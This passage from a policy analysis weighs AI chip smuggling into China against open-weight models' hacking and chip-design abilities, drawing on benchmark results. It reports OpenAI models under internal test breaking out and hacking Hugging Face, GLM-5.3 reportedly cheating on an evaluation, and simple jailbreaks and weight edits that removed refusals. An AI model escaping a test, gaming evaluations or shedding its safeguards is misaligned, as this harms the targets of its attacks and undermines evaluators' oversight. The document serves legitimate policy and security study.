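Estimates of the smuggling trade are very uncertain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases. The simulation models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, order in bulk from server builders or chipmakers, and send on part of what they receive.

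CNAS drew on reporting by six news outlets and its own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, although CNAS considers those data patchy and probably unreliable. If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024, but the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40% across CNAS's range. The estimate of more than 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025 is compatible with this, mainly because CNAS's range is so wide.

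Documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the relevant credentials. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

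Those two sets of purchases total roughly $15 million, in a trade where single criminal cases involve hundreds of millions. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, since it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. This is reasonable, but it also means the documents are better evidence of routes than of scale. The average shipment through Southeast Asia and India was worth about $268,000. CNAS describes one order in which servers with 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the average shipment would have held about five chips.

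Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that they falsified shipping papers, misdescribed the goods and hid the real recipients, and that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China.

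A much larger case is partly proven. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, and two associates (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

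Prosecutors also allege that when the manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025, the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left for China, and that some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The accusations against Liaw and the third defendant, who was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, remain allegations. Super Micro, the manufacturer widely believed to be involved, is not a defendant.

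Other prosecutions follow the same pattern. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui with sending over $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reported that a total of seventeen people had been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration.

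That statement mainly concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation since 2024. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025, and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Justice Department announced no charges against Megaspeed in its November statement. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

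The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang about these sales on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He attributed the leaks to his customers' customers, far down the supply chain. He was more guarded about Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections.

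Huang's general admission is strong evidence because it was against his company's interest. His belief that Megaspeed did not divert chips is weak evidence, because Megaspeed was a major customer and he has acknowledged an affair with one of its former executives. He also told senators that customers often left servers in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect all of them.

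Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In a letter of 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models this way on advanced Nvidia chips. A day later, the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict the practice. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, suppliers need an export licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

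Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from publication to obtain licences, so the route was not fully closed in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* cites a New York Times report that another data centre, in Malaysia, is expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. It is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. The new rule also requires licences for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, which could affect such plans.

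Some developers made do with chips they were allowed to buy. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that compared well with leading open models of the time. Gupta and colleagues found from its documentation and published code that Tencent had trained it on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules then in force. Tencent used a design that runs only part of the model on each piece of text, stored numbers less precisely to save memory, and split the model across many chips.

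*Whack-a-Chip* treats this as evidence that hardware controls are futile. The case supports only the narrower conclusion that one large company could build a competitive model in 2024 with permitted chips. It doesn't show what Tencent could have built with better chips, and Tencent reported using restricted A100 and H100 chips for other models. The United States then restricted the H20 in April 2025. Still, techniques like Tencent's lower the reward for smuggling.

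### What evaders might do if the cheap routes closed

In the smuggling cases that prosecutors and C4ADS describe, smugglers did not have to defeat any function inside a chip. They had to mislead a sales department, a customs officer or an inspector, and this was enough to move very large quantities of hardware. A smuggler who can get a server to China with a false customer name has no reason to pay a firmware engineer, so these cases are not evidence that smugglers could not have attacked the chips, or would not have tried if they had needed to.

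For most of this period, the chips also had few built-in controls to attack. Nvidia's location tool has been generally available only since May 2026, after most of the shipments in these cases. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators the company had developed and deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. Smugglers have had only a few months to react to it, so there is almost no evidence yet of how they respond to this kind of control.

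Location checks would interfere with some of the simpler ways of evading chip rules, though not with renting chips abroad. The alleged deception in the warehouse would fail against a system that requires a signed reply from each chip, because a replica server has no working chip to sign one. Servers still in their boxes are harder to judge. An authority would have to set a deadline after which it treats a silent chip as missing, and an honest customer whose building is late would miss it too. The checks would also be weaker for the H100 and H200 chips in Hsu's case, because Nvidia's tool provides no cryptographic attestation for that generation, so smugglers of those chips might still evade the checks without a serious technical attack.

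How much a language model matters therefore depends on which other routes remain open. Suppose, using invented figures, that re-exporting a chip with false papers costs an evader $3,000 on top of the purchase price, renting equivalent computing abroad costs an extra $6,000, and defeating the chip's control costs $10,000. If a model halves the cost of defeating the control to $5,000, re-exporting is still the cheapest route, but if re-exporting is blocked, the model makes defeating the control cheaper than renting.

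| Routes still open | Cheapest route without the model | Cheapest route with the model | Saved per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| False papers, renting, technical attack | False papers, $3,000 | False papers, $3,000 | $0 |
| Renting, technical attack | Renting, $6,000 | Technical attack, $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Technical attack only | Technical attack, $10,000 | Technical attack, $5,000 | $5,000 |

The same model is worthless to the evader in the table's first row but valuable to the one in the last. Better enforcement against paper fraud, the November rule on renting, and the Chip Security Act, which would make tracking harder to avoid, would all move the real situation toward the last row. Each of these measures makes it more important that the chip control itself is sound. Some evaders would presumably give up instead of trying to defeat it, or turn to permitted chips and Chinese ones, and nobody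 knows how many. Only part of any saving from using the model would come from its weights being open.

Large smuggling networks could probably pay for the engineer. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the Commerce Department's export office had $55 million a year for enforcement. At $50,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Liaw case would be about 50,000 chips. Spread across that many chips, a hypothetical $10 million spent on a reusable way to defeat the controls would add $200 per chip, or 0.4% of the price. A model that halved this expense would hardly affect the network's decision, although the network might still value the speed or secrecy.

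The universities that C4ADS identified bought far fewer chips, only 56 in total. Spread over those chips, the same $10 million would come to almost $180,000 each, about six times what they paid for the hardware. A buyer of that size would never commission a break, and it might lack the staff to produce one even with a very good model. But it may be able to get a break from someone else. Tiny Corp did the work on Nvidia's driver once and gave the result away, and a smuggling network could sell its own break to smaller dealers.

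Whether smugglers get a reusable break depends less on their own skill than on whether anyone capable looks for one and shares it. Open-weight models could make more people capable of this, including hobbyists and startups with no interest in smuggling. In their published accounts of the smuggling cases, prosecutors don't mention anyone using a language model against a chip. This is weak reassurance, because the smugglers didn't need one and no provider would have a record of a privately run model being used this way.

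## How well open models find and exploit software flaws

Anyone looking for a reusable way to break a chip's firmware would spend much of their time searching its code for mistakes and checking whether they can be exploited. Language models do similar work in tests of hacking ability, and several open-weight models now do it well. Some of the most careful comparisons come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

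### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with hosted models available by July 2026. Part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw, exploiting one, or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI rates 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

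GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models of February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though the top level had only eight expert tasks, too few to judge it with confidence. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

In the other part of the comparison, each model attempted a complete attack on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got no further than around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

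AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for a step or lost track of a long plan. A person working with the model could probably make up for poor planning more easily than for missing skill, so GLM-5.2 may help a competent attacker more than its range result suggests.

A stronger open model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, soon followed. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested it shortly before Moonshot released its weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. But The Last Ones has no active defenders, doesn't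 penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its builders put there on purpose.

One success in ten runs is a rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65% for ten runs and 90% for 22. On somebody else's network, each failure may alert the defenders. Someone attacking the firmware of a chip they own has no defenders to alert, so an unreliable model could be good enough, as long as failed attempts don't damage the chip.

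### From a flaw to a working exploit

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a program or piece of data that uses the flaw to make the target do something its maker did not intend. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is given a flaw and earns points for each milestone toward arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target.

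Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI found that K3 reached the highest milestone, full code execution, on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Partial success would be of very little use to someone attacking a chip control, because merely crashing the firmware does not unlock the chip.

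Within weeks, another open model, GLM-5.3, got past this limit. Z.ai released it in August, and Anthropic tested it in September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that surprised the security world in April, did so in 56 of 410. The two rates, 12% and 14%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. On 100 tasks drawn from Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

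Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting models like GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that the model is dangerous. CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the general finding. But the near-tie with Mythos Preview does not mean that GLM-5.3 matches the best hosted models. The strongest models CAISI tested reached full code execution on about half of the same 41 flaws, far above the rate of either GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, so CAISI probably included newer models or tested them under better conditions.

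In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 a more realistic task. Mozilla publishes corrected code for flaws in its Firefox browser before most users receive the update. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened a prepared web page would have lost files from their computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

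The $1,000 figure excludes most of what the work cost. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and a realistic test environment, and around another $100,000 on Chrome without success. An attacker would also have to pay for failed approaches, and the total could easily be higher for a poorly documented chip. The result is still impressive because the published fixes alone were not enough for the most recent versions, where the model also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw.

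There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Tenzai's staff are specialists, so the win doesn't show how much the models contributed. According to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a criminal in China running an automated attack program built on DeepSeek's model. The program chose its own targets within minutes, but both of its attempts to break in failed.

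### How far behind, in months

Testers often express the gap between open and hosted models as a lag, the number of months between the release of an open model and that of the hosted model that scored about the same. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 found a shorter lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

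| Estimate | Open model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

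AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. In October 2025, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% on a set of security exercises, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

An open model can be only a few months behind hosted models and still be much less capable. AISI put GLM-5.2 just four months behind, but the hosted models released in those months were so much better that the leaders scored three times as high on ExploitBench. The lag also seems to be longer for hacking than for other work, since Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in May 2026. The Decoder suggests this may be because developers train open models partly on the answers of hosted models, which refuse advanced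 hacking questions. This explanation is speculation, prompted by an American official's accusation against Moonshot, and GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later showed that a developer of open models could overcome any such handicap.

Two smaller tests suggest an even narrower gap. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which summarised a November 2026 WIRED report. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one organisation's network into another's. There, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. These results come from only two scenarios.

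The Israeli company A Security reported that two open models matched or beat the best hosted model in its test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and ran every model three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, as did the best hosted model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's models, and every model worked inside A Security's own attack software, which may have reduced the differences between them.

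#### What the lag implies for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, on 3 September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one would match Astra's hacking ability between early January and early April 2027. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used a lag of four to six months and expects open models to reach Astra's standard during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

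These dates assume that an open developer can repeat whatever made Astra better, and AISI warns against assuming this. AISI's July comparison covered hosted models only up to February. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Before April, the length of hacking task that the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both models clearly beat this trend, and that AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off leap or the start of a faster pace.

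The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview and nearly equalled it on ExploitBench. It looks weaker on long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios and that it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

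Results on AISI's hardest range suggest that matching Astra would be a bigger step. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range, a simulated research company with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route in. Both versions of Astra took over the company's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

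Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network. AISI's caveats, listed by Help Net Security, include that no human defenders responded, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI has published results for only three models, all from OpenAI and none of them open. Current open models would probably fail on Zero Energy, since GPT-5.6 Sol did.

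If an open model arrives on schedule, the designers of chip controls can look for flaws with the best hosted models seven months before attackers get an open equivalent. That is enough time to repair firmware but not to redesign a circuit, because adding a control to the leading chip designs might take one to four years.

### What the models cost to run

Open models were usually cheaper in these tests, sometimes by a very wide margin.

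| Work | Open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run of The Last Ones (AISI) | GLM-5.2, $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $85 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved (AISI) | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 |
| One attempt on a company network (Mediafax) | DeepSeek, $2–3 | GPT-6 Sol, $17–46 |
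| One confirmed flaw in a web application (Infosecurity Magazine) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.81; GLM-5.3, $10.49 | $9.54–31.85 |

Some of the differences depend on how the testers counted costs. AISI based its figures for open models on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the models elsewhere, and A Security counted only part of the cost of a full scan. A model with a low price per token can also cost more overall if it needs many attempts. In the October 2025 tests, OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini did as well as DeepSeek V3.1 or better, and cost about 35% less once TechRepublic accounted for retries.

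The savings would matter little to a large smuggling network. A thousand full range runs would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $85,000 with Opus, a difference smaller than the $50,000 price of each smuggled H100 chip in one reported order. A hobbyist or small reseller would notice the savings, and cheap attempts make it more practical to search widely for a flaw. But the advertised prices apply to a model on a company's servers, where the company can see the requests. A user who wants privacy has to buy or rent suitable hardware. Someone holding AI chips with only a reporting control could run the model on those chips, which still work at full speed.

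### What openness changes

The developer of an open model can't monitor private copies, ban their users or recall the weights. It can still train the model to refuse certain requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse such training.

Refusals hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro sometimes declined narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals with little effort. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, but the delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple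 techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic also altered a copy of the weights to make the model refuse less, and the altered copy could still do most of its normal work.

Hosted models are much more restrictive. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of advanced hacking requests, even with the wider access OpenAI gives vetted users. A special version for security work completed 95%. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it is stricter with accounts that look risky. These are the company's own figures. A persistent user would still sometimes get through, but each failed attempt gives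 OpenAI another reason to close the account.

Tests with safeguards off don't show which model would be more useful to someone with an illegal purpose, because that person can't use Astra as AISI tested it. They must choose between a hosted model that refuses most of the important requests and an open model that is several months behind but complies. The open model may well be more useful to them, and that difference is part of the added uplift from openness. The difference would be smaller if hosted models failed to recognise chip work as forbidden, which is possible because studying firmware looks much like ordinary engineering.

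Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models, faced this choice as a legitimate user in July 2026. OpenAI models undergoing an internal test had broken out and hacked the company, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. News coverage said that Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open model, and the company's incident report confirms this in a passage that the user foo12bar copied to a discussion forum. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' filters blocked these commands because the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

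Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to publicise the story. The passage also doesn't say how well GLM-5.2 did the job. Still, the story is good evidence that refusals can block serious technical work and that an open model can be used instead.

People disagree about whether open models' ability to find software flaws helps defenders or attackers more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, that attackers adapt much faster than organisations such as hospitals. ORF Middle East points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models, so many defenders have no alternative to open ones. Delangue's argument is weaker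 for chip controls, because the main defenders are a handful of large chip designers, who are well placed to get access to restricted models and need open ones less than a hospital does.

### What carries over to chips

The most relevant of these results for chips come from Anthropic's researchers, who worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. Kumari reports that they found exploitable flaws in graphics drivers, wireless drivers and network device software. A graphics driver runs on the server's main processor rather than on the GPU, but it is close to the firmware, and Nvidia's restriction on linking RTX 4090 cards was in the driver. The researchers were experts, so the result doesn't show what a beginner would have found with the model.

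The Firefox experiment suggests that a published firmware repair may reveal a flaw that stays open indefinitely on a diverted chip, because the chip's holder can refuse updates unless the control forces them. Firefox users are exposed only for the days or weeks until the update reaches them. It helps defenders that chipmakers usually distribute firmware in compiled form, which is much harder to study than the readable code Mozilla publishes. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from compiled Windows updates, but Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open models.

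Tests on networks are relevant to the servers that check chips' locations or sign their licences, which an attacker might break into without touching a chip. The Last Ones and Zero Energy approximate such a break-in reasonably well, but they lack defenders. That matters a great deal here, because an authority or chipmaker would presumably watch these servers closely and keep its most important keys in separate hardware.

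The biggest reason to expect worse results on chips is probably that their designs are secret. V8 and Firefox are open-source, so models may have seen their code in training. When Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code, a review found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Pogorelec. In some of those runs, the model used the remembered code only to confirm what it had already found, so its success rate would not necessarily fall by 80% on unfamiliar code. Open models also found most of the flaws in A Security's web applications, which were new, although web applications are among the most familiar kinds of software. Secrecy protects only some parts of a control. For example, the program that customers install for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open-source, so any model can read it.

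Much of the models' success also comes from fast trial and error. In the Firefox work, GLM-5.3 repeatedly crashed the browser, examined what had gone wrong and tried something else. A browser restarts in seconds, and the tester can run hundreds of copies at once. By contrast, a chip's security processor may reveal almost nothing about why an attempt failed, and a bad attempt may disable the chip. An attacker could avoid these problems by building an accurate simulation of the firmware, but that would be a substantial project and would require details that the manufacturer keeps secret.

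Irregular has tested hosted models on both real hardware and software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category, elite. Irregular does not separate hardware from software in these figures, and it has published no comparable result for an open model. In all of these tests, the evaluators provided the target and a working connection to it. Someone with a diverted chip has the target but may first need equipment and manual skill to reach the firmware, which cyber range scores do not measure.

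## How well language models handle chip designs and firmware

Most tests of hacking ability involve ordinary software, but a chip control consists of circuits and firmware. Chip designers would like models to write circuits, repair them and find security flaws before manufacture, and researchers have built benchmarks for each of these tasks. The results are the closest public evidence on whether a model could help someone study a chip control, although in most of the tests the model acts as a defender with the full design.

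Engineers describe digital circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code looks like a computer program, but it describes components that all work at once, in step with a clock. A simulator can run it on an ordinary computer before anyone makes the chip, so testers can check a language model's code automatically.

### What a model does in a security review

Suppose a chip shuts itself down at a temperature stored in a register, a small storage element that software can read and write. Only the operating system should be able to change the stored value. A model-assisted review, similar to the one in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), could go as follows.

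1. An engineer narrows the design down to the parts that matter for security, including this register.
2. The model receives the code for the register and a description of a known type of weakness, such as missing access control. It has to decide whether the code has that weakness.
3. The code accepts a new value whenever a write request arrives with the right address. A correct answer points out that nothing checks whether the request came from the operating system.
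4. The model writes a rule that a sound design must obey: a request from an ordinary program never changes the stored value.
5. A conventional verification tool tests the rule. If an ordinary program's request does change the value, the flaw is real and the engineer adds the missing check.

The flaw is easy to overlook because the register works correctly in normal use. The description of what the circuit should do may not mention the restriction either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsaid, Unsafe?* that the developers of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, list all 283 of its security countermeasures in configuration files separate from the functional description.

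Yang and colleagues then had models write circuits from descriptions that left out the protections. GPT-5.6-Luna, a hosted model, produced working code in 78% of cases, but its code passed the security tests in only 35%. For the open-weight GLM-5.2, the code worked in 76% of cases and passed the security tests in 18%. When the researchers named the relevant type of weakness, the security scores rose to 60% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 56% for GLM-5.2, though more of the circuits failed to work. All the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

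The models can evidently write many of the defences but often leave them out unless someone raises the subject. A user who already knows which weakness to look for may therefore get much more help from a model than a beginner would, although a model that can write a check may not detect that one is missing. For the same reason, chipmakers that let models write the circuits of a control could introduce flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture.

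### Writing and repairing chip code

In June 2025, Nvidia researchers published CVDP, a broad test of chip coding (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*). They had about 35 experienced hardware engineers write new problems, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training, and kept 783 of them. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026), Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde tested newer models on part of CVDP, both in a single pass and as agents that could edit files and run a simulator.

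Two other benchmarks use real bugs from open-source chip projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's files, and its repair must pass tests in simulation. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 bugs from six projects, and *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 511 issues from 114 projects.

| Test | Task | Best hosted model | Best open-weight model |
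|---|---|---|---|
| Pinckney and colleagues, June 2025 | Coding problems, single pass | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 34% | Llama 3.1 405B, 23% |
| Yubeaton and colleagues, March 2026 | Coding problems, single pass | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% | Kimi K2.5, 47% |
| Yubeaton and colleagues, March 2026 | Harder coding problems, with tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% | GLM-4.7, 28% |
| Cui and colleagues, April 2026 | Real bugs from 6 projects | GPT-5.4, 71% | GLM 5.1, 63% |
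| Zou and colleagues, May 2026 | Real issues from 114 projects | Claude Opus 4.7, 39% | Qwen3-Coder-480B, 32% |

People had already solved all of these problems, since engineers wrote the reference answers for CVDP and the projects' developers fixed the bugs. But the scores don't measure how models compare with an engineer working under the same limits.

The rise between the first two rows is partly misleading, because Yubeaton and colleagues appear to have left out the problems that need a commercial simulator, which models find hardest. They used only free tools, and their percentages fit a set of 302 problems, which is about how many single-pass coding problems in CVDP don't need one. Without the simulator problems, the 2025 results work out at about 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28% for Llama. On that basis, the best hosted score rose by about 15 percentage points in nine months and the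 best open score by about 19.

Open models did much worse when they had to use tools. Kimi K2.5 crashed in 39% of its runs with the basic agent, compared with 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-4.7 checked its code with a compiler about six times per run, but Yubeaton and colleagues suspect it made little use of the results. On easy problems, the open models were nearly as good as the hosted ones.

Two of the six projects in HWE-Bench, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are "roots of trust", security designs that a chip's other protections depend on. Location verification and licensing would both rely on hardware of this general kind. On OpenTitan, GLM 5.1 repaired 152 of 245 bugs and GPT-5.4 repaired 157. On Caliptra, which had only 16 bugs, GLM 5.1 repaired 11 and GPT-5.4 repaired 15, a wider gap in percentage terms.

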